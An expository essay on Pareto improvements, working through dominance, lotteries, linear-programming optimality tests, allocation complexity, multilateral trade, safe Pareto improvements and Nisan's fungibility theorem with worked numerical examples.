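# Pareto improvements and the agent that takes all of them

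## What counts as a Pareto improvement

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes things better in at least one respect and worse in none. Economists mostly use the term for changes in the welfare of different people, but it can also apply to the different things a single agent wants, such as pay and free time for someone choosing a job. A situation is Pareto-optimal if no such change is available. Much of the idea's appeal is that people can endorse a Pareto improvement without first deciding how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

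The name comes from the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), but Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described the idea earlier, in 1881. Edgeworth considered two people bargaining over two quantities and looked for the settlements from which no small step raises both parties' utility. He called the line of such settlements the contract curve. Pareto's definition dates from 1906, as Ehrgott (2012) recounts in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, and describes a position from which no very small move helps everyone or harms everyone. Under modern definitions, a move of any size is an improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Pareto's term was "maximum ophelimity", and the earliest use of "Pareto optimum" that Ehrgott found is by I. M. D. Little in 1950. Mathematicians had meanwhile arrived at the same idea under other names, which is why "efficient",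 "nondominated", "noninferior" and "admissible" can all mean Pareto-optimal. Economists have moved from "Pareto-optimality" towards "Pareto-efficiency" since the 1970s, according to *Pareto-Optimality or Pareto-Efficiency* (Berthonnet and Delclite, 2015), which studied a database of 10,000 publications.

### Five options and two objectives

Take an agent that must pick one option from an option set X, meaning everything it could choose. The things it wants more of are its objectives, and each objective i comes with a number uᵢ(x), a score, for every option x. Option x *dominates* option y when two conditions hold:

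- uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every objective i;
- uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for at least one objective i.

A Pareto improvement is the move from y to an option that dominates it. An option is *Pareto-optimal* when nothing in X dominates it, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of all Pareto-optimal options, or of their scores. (Where the numbers are costs, the inequality signs turn round and nothing else changes.)

Five options are enough to show most of what the concept does.

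| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Options that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | B, E |
| B | 3 | 3 | E |
| E | 4 | 4 | none |
| C | 8 | 1 | none |
| D | 1 | 8 | none |

B is a Pareto improvement on A because it scores one point higher on each objective, and E is a Pareto improvement on B for the same reason. Nothing improves on E, because C and D, the only options that score higher on one objective, score much lower on the other. Nothing improves on C either, because no other option reaches 8 on the first objective, and nothing improves on D, because no other option matches its score on the second. So C, D and E are all Pareto-optimal, though their scores are very different.

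On a graph with one objective on each axis, an option dominates any option below it and to its left. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* uses this kind of graph for two farmers who each choose between a pesticide and a gentler method of pest control. If both use the gentler method, they get 3 each, and if both use the pesticide, they get 2 each. If only one uses the pesticide, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1. The only dominated outcome is the one where both use the pesticide, since both farmers do better when both use the gentler method.

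An option meets a looser standard, *weak Pareto optimality*, when no available option is strictly better on every objective. Suppose the agent could also choose an option scoring (8,0). C dominates it, with the same first score and a better second one, so (8,0) is not Pareto-optimal. It is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because no option scores above 8 on the first objective and so none beats it on both. Every Pareto-optimal option is also weakly Pareto-optimal, but (8,0) shows that the reverse is not true.

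Writers use "strong", "strict" and "weak" inconsistently when they describe Pareto improvements. Some keep "strong Pareto improvement" for a change that makes everyone better off. Others use "strong" or "strict" when nobody loses and at least one party gains. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), a paper on games, uses "strict" in this second sense, and its "weak" improvement doesn't require anyone to gain, so every outcome is a weak improvement on itself. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) also ties "Strong Pareto" to cases where nobody loses and at least one party gains, though there the phrase names a rule that a collective ranking should obey. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) calls an outcome "weakly Pareto dominated" when there is another outcome that every agent strictly prefers, even though this is the strongest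 form of dominance.

There is some logic to that last usage. The stricter the definition of an improvement, the easier it is for an outcome to have none, so an outcome passes only a weak test of optimality if no alternative is better on every objective. Still, it is simplest to use "Pareto improvement" alone for a change that is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, and to write "better on every objective" when that is the case.

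### How the option set decides what is optimal

Whether B dominates A depends only on those two options, but B is Pareto-optimal only if no available option dominates it. B therefore becomes Pareto-optimal if E is removed, and any option can be Pareto-optimal if the alternatives are poor enough.

Adding options can have the opposite effect, and one way to add them is to allow lotteries. A *lottery* is a choice among options by chance with known probabilities. Its score on each objective is the expected value, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of C or D scores ½ × 8 + ½ × 1 = 4.5 on the first objective and the same on the second, so its score of (4.5, 4.5) dominates E. An agent that cares about expected scores and can toss a coin should therefore not settle for E.

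The coin doesn't have to be fair. If C comes up with probability p and D otherwise, the expected scores are (1 + 7p, 8 − 7p). Both are at least 4 when p is between 3/7 and 4/7, so every lottery in that range dominates E.

The lottery dominates E only in expectation, before the coin toss. After the toss, the agent holds either C or D and scores 1 on one objective, where E would have guaranteed it 4.

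Lotteries let the agent reach every point on the straight line between any two of the five options' dots on the graph, and lotteries over those lotteries let it reach everything in between. The reachable points form a solid triangle with corners at A, C and D, and B and E lie inside it. The frontier, which was three isolated points, becomes the whole edge from D to C. The triangle is *convex*, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In symbols, if s and t are two score points in a convex set, then ps + (1 − p)t is also in the set for every p from 0 to 1.

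Without convexity, a frontier can have dents, which lotteries between options fill in. E sits in a dent: it is undominated but lies inside the line joining its neighbours. HET Website's *The Paretian System* makes the same point about the frontier of utilities that an economy can give two people, which generally has to slope downward but need not bulge outward.

Side payments can also enlarge the set of Pareto improvements. *Pareto Concepts* (2019), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, describes a country choosing between protectionism, which gives capital 4 and labour 9, and free trade, which gives capital 12 and labour 2. Neither option dominates the other. But if capital pays labour 7.5 under free trade, capital ends up with 4.5 and labour with 9.5, so both do better than under protectionism. The example assumes that a unit of money is worth a unit of utility to everyone, and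 that capital actually makes the payment.

An agent often learns something before it acts, which also enlarges its option set. A *policy* is a plan that specifies an action for every possible observation. If the agent sees a fair coin land before choosing among A to E, it has five possible responses to heads and five to tails, which makes 25 policies. One of them is "C after heads, D after tails", and its expected scores are again (4.5, 4.5). This policy dominates E even though neither C nor D does, so an agent that looks for improvements only among single actions will miss it.

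Unlike the agent described so far, an *expected utility maximiser* has a single utility function rather than a list of scores. The function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent's choices maximise the probability-weighted average of that number. If its utility were the sum of the two scores, C and D would each have a utility of 9, any lottery between them would have an expected utility of 9, and E would have a utility of 8. Such an agent has already decided to trade off the objectives one for one. The definition of Pareto-optimality requires no such decision, although under suitable conditions an outsider can describe a Pareto-optimal choice as the maximum of a weighted sum.

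### What the concept leaves open

An agent cannot use Pareto-optimality to choose among Pareto optima, such as C, D and E in the original set. According to the HET Website, Knut Wicksell objected early on that Pareto had confused Pareto-optimality with the best state of society, when there are infinitely many Pareto-optimal allocations and only one social optimum. Pareto more or less saw the difficulty, according to Mornati's *Pareto Optimum*. In 1913 he responded by turning from economics to sociology, where a government compares people's satisfactions by its own, admittedly arbitrary, standards.

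A Pareto-efficient outcome can be very unequal. CORE Econ gives the example of a society in which a few people have nearly all the food and others starve. If those few eat everything they have and get at least some pleasure from every bite, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, because nobody can feed the starving without taking food from someone else. Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, recalls warming to Amartya Sen's remark that a society can be Pareto-optimal "and still be perfectly disgusting". The young Kanbur was outraged that moving a dollar from a billionaire to a pauper does not count as a Pareto improvement.

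Kanbur later partly reversed his position. Suppose two people are equally poor, and a reform would give one of them 100 and take 30 from the other, while a redesigned version would give each of them 30. The first version reduces the total shortfall below the poverty line by 70 and the second by only 60, but Kanbur prefers the second because he is unwilling to let one poor person's gain offset another's loss. That seems to me a reason for caution about adding scores up, though it is a value judgement, and someone who accepts the sum will reasonably prefer the first version.

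The concept also needs no common unit, because dominance compares pay only with pay and free time only with free time. Multiplying every score on the second objective by 100 therefore changes nothing. Pareto wanted this because he held that nobody can add or compare utility across people. Comparing lotteries requires a little more, since an average is meaningful only if the gaps between scores are. If we replace every score in the example with its square root, E becomes (2, 2), while an even chance of C or D averages about 1.91 on each objective and no longer dominates E. Multiplying all of an objective's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, still doesn't affect dominance, even if the number and constant differ between objectives.

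A *Kaldor-Hicks improvement*, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is a change whose winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. Free trade without the payment of 7.5 is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because labour goes from 9 to 2.

The Pareto principle is too strict to settle many choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* observes that most public policies hurt somebody, and the principle can't rank those. Adding objectives makes this problem worse. If two options have independent random scores with no ties, the chance that one dominates the other is one in two with two objectives and one in 512 with ten. But a short list is also risky, because a change can pass on every listed objective and still damage something that nobody listed.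 The University of Chicago similarly notes that Pareto improvements are beyond dispute only if utility is all that matters.

Finally, moving from a non-optimal option to an optimal one isn't always a Pareto improvement. C is Pareto-optimal and A is not, yet going from A to C lowers the second score from 2 to 1. An agent at A that accepts only Pareto improvements can move to B or to E. If the set of options is finite, such moves eventually end at an optimum, but the agent will never reach C.

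## Taking improvements one after another until none is left

An agent at A can reach a Pareto optimum by repeatedly switching to an available option that dominates its current one, until no such option remains. To do this, it must be able to tell whether any improvement is left, which can be easy or very hard depending on the option set.

### Testing whether an improvement remains

Without lotteries, the agent can test E by comparing it with the four other options. With lotteries there are infinitely many alternatives, but the agent can cover them all by solving a linear programme, which means maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. Let sᵢ be the current score on objective i, and let pₓ be the probability that a lottery gives option x. The lottery's expected gain on objective i is gᵢ = Σₓ pₓuᵢ(x) − sᵢ. The agent then solves this problem:

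- maximise the total gain, Σᵢ gᵢ;
- subject to gᵢ ≥ 0 for every objective, pₓ ≥ 0 for every option, and Σₓ pₓ = 1.

Keeping the current option gives a total gain of zero. If no lottery gives more than zero, the current option is Pareto-optimal, because a lottery that dominated it would have at least one positive gain and no negative ones, so its total would be above zero. If the maximum is above zero, the lottery that achieves it is an improvement.

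For E, the current scores are (4, 4), a total of 8. The total is 4 for A, 6 for B, and 9 for both C and D, so no lottery can have an expected total above 9, and the total gain can't exceed 1. The lotteries between C and D that dominate E achieve that gain, so the maximum is 1 and E fails the test. If the agent takes the even chance of C or D and runs the test again from (4.5, 4.5), the maximum is zero.

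One run is always enough to reach an optimum. Anything that dominated the solution would also satisfy the constraints and have a larger total, but the solution already has the largest total. The programme can have several solutions, though. For E they include (4, 5), (4.5, 4.5) and (5, 4), and the choice among them depends on the units. If the agent multiplies the second objective by 100, the only solution left is the one that was (4, 5) in the old units. Changing the units doesn't affect whether the maximum is zero.

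### When the options are ways of dividing goods

Computers can solve linear programmes with many thousands of options, but some option sets are too large to list. Two people can divide 50 indivisible goods between them in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about 1.1 quadrillion. *Three New Complexity Results for Resource Allocation Problems* (2008) proved that checking whether such a division is Pareto-optimal is coNP-complete, even if each person's utility is additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods' separate values. Anyone can quickly check a proposed improvement, but no method can quickly determine in every case whether one exists unless P = NP, which is an open question.

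*Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) shows that the problem is this hard even for two people, using the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. In a simplified version of the argument, Ann owns five goods worth 3, 7, 12, 19 and 28 to both her and Bob. Bob owns a painting worth 40 to him and 40.5 to her. Bob won't accept goods worth less than 40 for it, and Ann won't give goods worth more than 40.5. Since her goods have whole-number values, the only possible improvement is to swap the painting for goods worth exactly 40, such as those worth 12 and 28. If the painting were worth 33 to Bob and 33.5 to Ann, there would be no improvement, because no selection of her goods adds up to 33. Five goods allow only 32 selections, but each additional good doubles the number.

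With two people, the known hardness proofs rely on large numbers. *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (2016) found that with many people the problem is hard even when the numbers are small and everyone starts with just two objects. It can also be hard when utilities are very simple. *On Pareto-Optimal and Fair Allocations with Personalized Bi-Valued Utilities* (2025) shows that checking is coNP-complete even when each person assigns only two different values to goods, if those values can be fractional.

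When utilities are additive, it is easy to find *some* Pareto-optimal division by giving each good to whoever values it most, as *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* points out. But this may leave someone with nothing. It is hard to find an optimum that is no worse for anyone than the starting point, and a fast method for doing so would also be a fast test of optimality. Settling for an approximately best division doesn't avoid the problem. *Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions* (2026) notes that a division can be guaranteed to be approximately best and still leave a Pareto improvement untaken.

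The linear programme can still help when utilities are additive, because it can test for a stricter standard. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) describes this standard, *fractional Pareto-optimality*, which a division meets if nobody could improve on it even by splitting goods. If the programme finds no improvement with split goods, there is none with whole goods either. If it does find one, there may still be no improvement with whole goods, because the division may be like E, which only a lottery can improve on. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) proved that when the task is to match the members of one group with those of another, every Pareto-optimal matching is also fractionally Pareto-optimal, so the test is conclusive for these problems.

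### Why the process stops

Suppose the option set is finite and the agent always finds an improvement if there is one. A Pareto improvement lowers none of the scores and raises at least one, so the sum of the scores rises with every step. The agent therefore never returns to an option it has left, and with N options it can take at most N − 1 steps. It stops only when no available option dominates the one it holds, which makes that option a Pareto optimum. If the agent moved at all, its final option also dominates its first, because no score fell along the way and at least one rose.

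We use the sum only in the proof. The objectives don't need a common unit, because the proof works equally well if we first multiply each objective by any positive number. The agent doesn't maximise the sum. Without lotteries, an agent that starts at A ends at E, where the sum is 8, although it is 9 at both C and D.

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) applies this argument to software agents that trade indivisible goods without money. One deal can move any number of goods among any number of agents. The agents accept every *cooperatively rational* deal, meaning one that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. Whichever of these deals they make first, they end at a Pareto-optimal allocation. The proof would fail if every agent insisted on a strict gain, because an agent might then keep a good that is worthless to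 it but valuable to someone else.

The guarantee depends on allowing complicated deals. Endriss and colleagues also proved that any deal can be necessary, unless it splits into separate deals between separate groups of agents. To see why, pick a starting allocation and a target allocation, and let each agent value its target bundle at 1. Let every agent except one also value its starting bundle at 1, and let all other bundles be worth 0. At the start, only that one agent has a utility of 0. An improvement must give this agent its target bundle and leave each of the others with either its starting bundle or its target bundle. If the deal doesn't split, only the target allocation meets these conditions, so the agents have to make the whole deal at once. So whatever kind of complicated deal a negotiation protocol rules out, agents with certain preferences will get stuck.

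If each good is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent, and a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods, the agents can reach an optimum through simple deals that each transfer one good.

The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is a similar claim about bargaining in general. It holds that people with well-defined property rights and no transaction costs will bargain to an efficient outcome. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, proves a version of it for finitely many people and goods. The proof assumes *ideal exchanges*: whenever some other distribution would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, people move to such a distribution, however many of them have to take part. Lü concedes that the theorem then seems almost tautological, since the definition of an ideal exchange already refers to Pareto-optimality. It is doubtful whether people would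 notice and carry out every such exchange.

### Trading two at a time

Lü assumes ideal exchanges because ordinary trade between two people can get stuck. In this example, three owners have one good each.

| Owner | Holds | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y, x, z |
| 2 | z | x, z, y |
| 3 | y | z, y, x |

Owner 1 wants owner 3's y, but owner 3 would get x in return and ranks x last. The other two pairs have the same problem. But if all three trade at once, each can have their favourite. Owner 2 could also reach the same result in two steps, by swapping z for y with owner 3 and then y for x with owner 1. The first swap leaves owner 2 worse off until the second goes through, so someone who accepts only Pareto improvements would refuse it.

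Being able to divide the goods doesn't solve the problem. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, give an example with three traders and three divisible goods:

- trader 1 holds one unit each of goods 1 and 2, and values them at 2 and 1 per unit;
- trader 2 holds one unit each of goods 2 and 3, and values them at 2 and 1;
- trader 3 holds one unit each of goods 3 and 1, and values them at 2 and 1.

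The good each trader lacks is worth nothing to them. Trader 1 would like more of good 1, which trader 3 also holds, but can only offer good 2, which trader 3 doesn't want. The other pairs face the same problem, so no two traders can make a Pareto improvement on their own. But if each trader gives half a unit of their less valued good to the trader who values it most, everyone gives up something worth 0.5 to them and receives something worth 1.

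With money, they could do this in pairs. Suppose each trader also holds one unit of money and values it at 1. Trader 1 can buy half a unit of good 1 from trader 3 for 0.75, and both gain 0.25, because the half unit is worth 1 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller. Trader 1 can then sell half a unit of good 2 to trader 2 for 0.75, and trader 2 can sell half a unit of good 3 to trader 3 for the same price. Each trader ends up with their original amount of money and is better off by 0.5.

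Allan Feldman showed in 1973 that if everyone holds and values a particular good, then under standard assumptions an allocation that no pair of traders can improve on is Pareto-optimal. Goldman and Starr explain that such a good acts like money. Each pair trades until they agree on the price, in terms of this good, of everything they both hold, and because everyone has some of it, those prices form a single price system. Having one trader who holds some of every good and acts as an intermediary is also enough. If groups of up to t people can trade, the result still holds when t − 2 of the traders have none of the common good.

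Lü replaces z with a $20 bill to argue that money doesn't solve the three owners' problem. But only owner 2 has the bill, and nobody can divide it, so the example doesn't contradict Feldman. Money helps when everyone has some and can pay in small amounts. In the model in *Reaching an Equilibrium of Prices and Holdings of Goods Through Direct Buying and Selling* (Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar, 2023), pairs of agents trade one good at a time for money, and only when both gain. Their holdings converge to a Pareto optimum, provided that the trading process keeps returning to every agent and every good.

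Even with money, trading one good at a time can miss an improvement if goods are worth more together. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, one agent holds two goods worth 7 together but only 2 and 3 separately. Another agent values the pair at 8 and each good alone at 3. If the holder sold one good, the other would be worth only 2 or 3 to it, a loss of 5 or 4, and the buyer would pay at most 3. Selling both for 7.5 benefits both agents.

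Restrictions on preferences can take the place of money. In *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets*, Beynier, Maudet and colleagues (2019) studied markets in which everyone owns exactly one good and swaps it only for something better. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the goods can be put in one order, the same for everyone, so that each person likes a good less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Houses ordered by size might be an example. With such preferences, an allocation that no two people can improve on by swapping is always Pareto-optimal, and no larger class of preferences guarantees this. The three owners' preferences aren't single-peaked, because each of x, y and z is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle one of three goods last.

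Long cycles of exchange are often impractical, so it is useful to know when short ones are enough. Kidney exchange programmes, for instance, usually allow cycles of only two or three pairs because of time constraints.

### Steps that keep shrinking, and options without a best

The stopping proof also relied on the option set being finite. Suppose instead that one objective can take any value from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed. An agent that starts at 0 and gains 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on makes an improvement at every step. But its total gain never exceeds 1/2, even though 1 is available.

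The agent can avoid this by taking at least a fixed fraction of the largest available gain at every step. To prove that this works, let S be the set of available score points. S must be *bounded*, so that scores can't grow without limit, and *closed*, so that if a sequence of points in S approaches some point, that point is in S too. For any s in S, let G(s) be the largest total gain available without lowering any score. This is the same quantity as in the linear programme, and it is zero exactly when s is Pareto-optimal. Let c be a fixed number above 0 and at most 1, and suppose every step from a point s gains at least cG(s) in total.

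1. Take a step from s to s′. Any point that is at least as good as s′ on every objective is also at least as good as s, and its total gain over s′ is its total gain over s minus what the agent has just gained. So G(s′) ≤ (1 − c)G(s).
2. After n steps, the largest remaining gain is at most (1 − c)ⁿ times what it was at the start, which shrinks towards zero.
3. Each score never falls and is bounded, so the scores converge to some point s\*. Since S is closed, s\* is in S.
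4. Suppose that a point t in S dominated s\*. Then t would be at least as good as every point the agent had visited, and its total gain over each of them would be at least its total gain over s\*, which is positive. G would therefore never fall below that positive number, which contradicts the second step. So nothing dominates s\*.

With c = ½, less than a thousandth of the gain available at the start remains after ten steps. The agent may never reach the optimum exactly, but it can get arbitrarily close.

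If S isn't closed, there may be no optimum. Suppose a bottle of wine improves forever, so that opening it on day n scores 1 − 1/(n + 1) and never opening it scores 0. Waiting one more day is always better, so no day is best. An agent that keeps accepting improvements to its plan will never open the bottle and will get the worst possible score. Choosing the steps more cleverly can't help. The agent has to settle for a nearly optimal plan, such as opening the bottle on day 99, when waiting longer would add less than 0.01. Unbounded sets can cause the same problem, for example if the agent may name any number and receives that amount.

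### Improvements that nobody can take alone

The earlier pest control example is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each farmer does better by using the pesticide whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. Moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement, but neither farmer can make that move alone, because a farmer who stops using the pesticide while the other continues drops from 2 to 1. The example therefore doesn't meet the stopping proof's assumption that someone can choose any option in the set.

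Binding commitments can change this. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who act through representatives and can see each other's instructions. Each player can instruct their representative to cooperate if the other player's instruction is identical, and to defect otherwise. If both do so, the representatives cooperate, and neither player can gain by giving a different instruction.

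Even when parties can make binding deals, they may hide what a deal is worth to them in the hope of better terms. Endriss and colleagues note that this can cause a deal that would benefit everyone to fail, and that their results apply only if such deals don't fail this way.

### Which optimum the agent reaches

The order of the steps usually determines where the process ends. An agent that starts at A and can use lotteries could end up anywhere on the frontier from (2, 7) to (7, 2). But if its first improvement takes it to (2, 6), it must finish between (2, 7) and (3, 6), because neither score can fall in later steps. If it goes to (6, 2) first, it must finish between (6, 3) and (7, 2). Both first steps are Pareto improvements on A, and each rules out most of the frontier.

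Markets show the same path dependence. When Deride and colleagues simulated their trading process, agents who started with the same holdings reached different final holdings and prices, depending on who happened to meet and which good they traded. The outcome also depends on the initial holdings. In Lü's example of a single good that everybody wants, whoever has it keeps it, and every distribution is Pareto-optimal. In the housing markets that Beynier and colleagues studied, improving swaps can't reach some Pareto-optimal allocations.

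Side payments, like the one from capital to labour in the free-trade example, remove part of this dependence on order. Endriss and colleagues show that a deal raises the agents' total utility exactly when some set of payments makes it worthwhile for everyone involved. Any sequence of such deals ends at an allocation with the highest possible total. The order can still affect how much money each agent ends with. The result also assumes that everyone can afford the payments.

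Parties who know that the first step matters may disagree about which one to take, and sometimes they can't agree on what counts as an improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* illustrates this with the game of Chicken, where each of two players chooses to dare or to swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they get −9 each. They could toss a coin to decide who dares, which would be worth 3 to each of them on average and would prevent both from daring. But a player who expects the other to swerve anyway expects to get 5 and will turn down the coin toss. If both players think like this, they will find no agreement that both consider an improvement. Even a player who doesn't expect the other to swerve has a reason to pretend otherwise.

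*Safe Pareto improvements* are a way round this disagreement. They change how the parties bargain in a way that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they were going to use. In the main example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two countries claim the same desert, and their representatives will decide whether to demand it or give way. If both demand it and back the demand with an army, a devastating war follows. The countries can agree to raise no armies and to instruct their representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make demands exactly as often, but nobody dies if both do. Neither country needs to predict what the representatives will do. The argument assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way and ignore options that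 are worse for them whatever the other side does. Under specific assumptions of this kind, finding safe Pareto improvements is NP-complete.

Payments make safe improvements possible in more cases. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* adds an option to Chicken that lets the second player concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, since swerving is always better. But the two can jointly commit to using it with a payment, which lets them split a total of 8 instead of the 6 they would get if one dared and the other swerved. With this and similar commitments, they can move every payoff in the original game halfway towards 5. Each player then gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash, and a player who swerves while the other dares gets 3 instead of 1.

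The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, applies the idea to AI systems that can make credible commitments. In one example, two systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will fight for control without the device. Both would do better this way than if the device were triggered, and they don't have to agree on a fair share.

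Parties may still refuse a safe improvement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they may worry that others will demand more once conflict is less harmful. They may also insist on different safe improvements, which renews the original conflict as a disagreement over which one to adopt. The Center's agenda cites a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues that gives conditions under which every party prefers to take part in the same safe improvement. These include assumptions about how a party expects those who opt out to behave, and the Center plans to examine how well the results hold without them.

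## Finding the weights behind a Pareto-optimal choice

An agent that keeps accepting Pareto improvements can reach an optimum without comparing its objectives with each other, because at each step it only has to check that no score falls. But if lotteries are available, an observer can always find weights that make the final choice look like the result of such a comparison.

*Weights* are nonnegative numbers w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, that multiply the objectives before we add them into one score, Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ. The ratio of two weights is an *exchange rate*. With weights of 2 and 1, the agent would give up two units of the second objective for one unit of the first.

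The central theorem is that if the set S of attainable score points is convex and s\* is a Pareto-optimal point in S, then there are weights for which no point in S has a larger weighted sum than s\*.

In the running example with lotteries, (4.5, 4.5) is Pareto-optimal, and the weights behind it are equal. The scores for C and D each add up to 9. No lottery's scores can add up to more, and (4.5, 4.5) reaches that total. On the graph, the line u₁ + u₂ = 9 runs along the edge from D to C, and every other attainable point lies below it.

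### The proof

A *hyperplane* is the set of points where a weighted sum has some fixed value. With two objectives it is a line, and with three it is a plane. The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem: if two convex sets share no points, some hyperplane has one set on each side, though either set may touch it.

1. Let Q be the set of all score points, attainable or not, that would be a Pareto improvement on s\*. Q is convex, because if two points are at least as good as s\* on every objective and better on at least one, so is every point between them.
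2. Since s\* is Pareto-optimal, nothing in Q is attainable. Q and S therefore have no point in common.
3. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, and a number b such that Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ ≤ b for every s in S and Σᵢ wᵢtᵢ ≥ b for every t in Q.
4. None of these numbers is negative. Suppose w₁ were. Take s\* and raise its first score by M. The new point is in Q however large M is, but its weighted sum differs from that of s\* by w₁M, so a large enough M would push it below b. That contradicts step 3.
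5. Now raise every score of s\* by a tiny amount ε. The new point is in Q, so its weighted sum is at least b. Since ε can be as small as we like, the weighted sum of s\* itself must be at least b. But s\* is also in S, so its weighted sum is at most b. It therefore equals b, and no attainable point exceeds it.

The weights can't be negative because more of an objective always counts in favour of an option, however much more it is.

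Only step 3 needs S to be convex. Without lotteries, E is Pareto-optimal but maximises no weighted sum. To score at least as high as C, E would need 4w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 8w₁ + w₂, which means 3w₂ ≥ 4w₁. To score at least as high as D, it would need 3w₁ ≥ 4w₂. Adding these inequalities gives 3(w₁ + w₂) ≥ 4(w₁ + w₂), which is impossible when the weights are nonnegative and not both zero.

### The fungibility theorem

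The mathematics is old, but Nisan, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, put it to a new use in *A fungibility theorem* (2013). Nisan credits the result to an earlier forum post by Stuart Armstrong, who was interested in bargaining. In a later post, *Gains from trade*, Armstrong argued that two agents who expect to meet often should put their utility functions on a common scale, add them and both maximise the sum.

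Nisan applied the theorem to one person with several values. The usual argument for maximising expected utility is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms behaves like an expected utility maximiser. Nisan objected that this gives no guidance to people whose preferences break the axioms. For example, someone might prefer being an astronaut to being a mermaid, a dinosaur to an astronaut, and a mermaid to a dinosaur. Maximising any utility function would mean acting against at least one of those preferences, so it is unclear why this person should adopt one.

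Nisan's answer treats each thing a person cares about, such as their family's welfare, the survival of civilisation or the total welfare of mammals, as an objective. The person chooses a policy for the rest of their life. The attainable scores on these objectives form a convex set, because the person can choose between any two policies at random today. By the theorem, every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. The ratios of the weights act as exchange rates, such as the number of dollars an hour of one's time is worth. Nisan concluded that people have reason to adopt certain weighted sums, because maximising one of them would get them more of the things they value without sacrificing any.

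Nisan also noted that the proof is essentially the one behind several older results, including Abraham Wald's complete class theorem in statistics and the second welfare theorem in economics, and that John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. The second welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, a market can produce any Pareto-optimal allocation as its equilibrium if people start with suitable endowments. Nisan called it "virtually the same theorem" under a different interpretation. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that although the proofs share a method, their hyperplanes lie in different spaces. In the welfare theorem, the axes are quantities of goods and the hyperplane's slope gives their prices, while here the axes are scores and the slope gives the weights.

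In *Proof of fungibility theorem*, Nisan adds that the list of values has to be finite and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that an optimum exists.

### Why adopting weights may not be an improvement

Nisan's conclusion does not follow from the theorem alone. The theorem starts from a Pareto-optimal choice and shows that there are weights for which that choice maximises the weighted sum of the objectives. An agent that starts with weights and maximises the weighted sum may do worse than before on some objective.

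Suppose the agent holds A, which scores (2, 2), and can use lotteries. If it gives the first objective even slightly more weight, it will pick C and do worse than A on the second. If it gives the second objective more weight, it will pick D and do worse than A on the first. Only equal weights can lead to a Pareto improvement on A, but they don't guarantee one, because C, D and every lottery between them tie at 9. The agent also needs a tie-breaking rule that selects a lottery in which the probability of C is between 1/7 and 6/7, since any other lottery between C and D scores below 2 on one objective.

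The agent has more room for error if the frontier is curved. Suppose it can reach any nonnegative scores with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 100, a quarter of a disc, and currently has (5, 5). Equal weights lead to about (7.07, 7.07), which is better on both objectives. Weights of 3 and 1 lead to about (9.49, 3.16), which is worse on the second objective. Any ratio of weights between 0.58 and 1.73 gives a Pareto improvement, but the agent can't tell which ratios do this until it has worked out where they lead.

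It could instead use the linear programme described earlier to find an optimum that dominates its current option, and then work out the weights. But by then it has already made the choice that the weights were supposed to guide. A commenter on Nisan's post made this point about two people who want an AI to act for them. They could find a fair bargain, derive weights from the slope of the frontier there, and program the AI to maximise the weighted sum, but the AI would only recompute that bargain. Another commenter accepted that the theorem's only guidance on choosing weights is that they can't be negative, but argued that it is still useful because people who can agree on a solution can then delegate the choice to an agent that knows only the weighted sum. That is a reasonable defence for a single choice, though Wei Dai objected that a different option set may call for different weights.

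### What zero weights let through

Conversely, any option that maximises a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive. An option that dominated it would score at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, so its weighted sum would be larger. This argument doesn't need convexity, so it also holds without lotteries.

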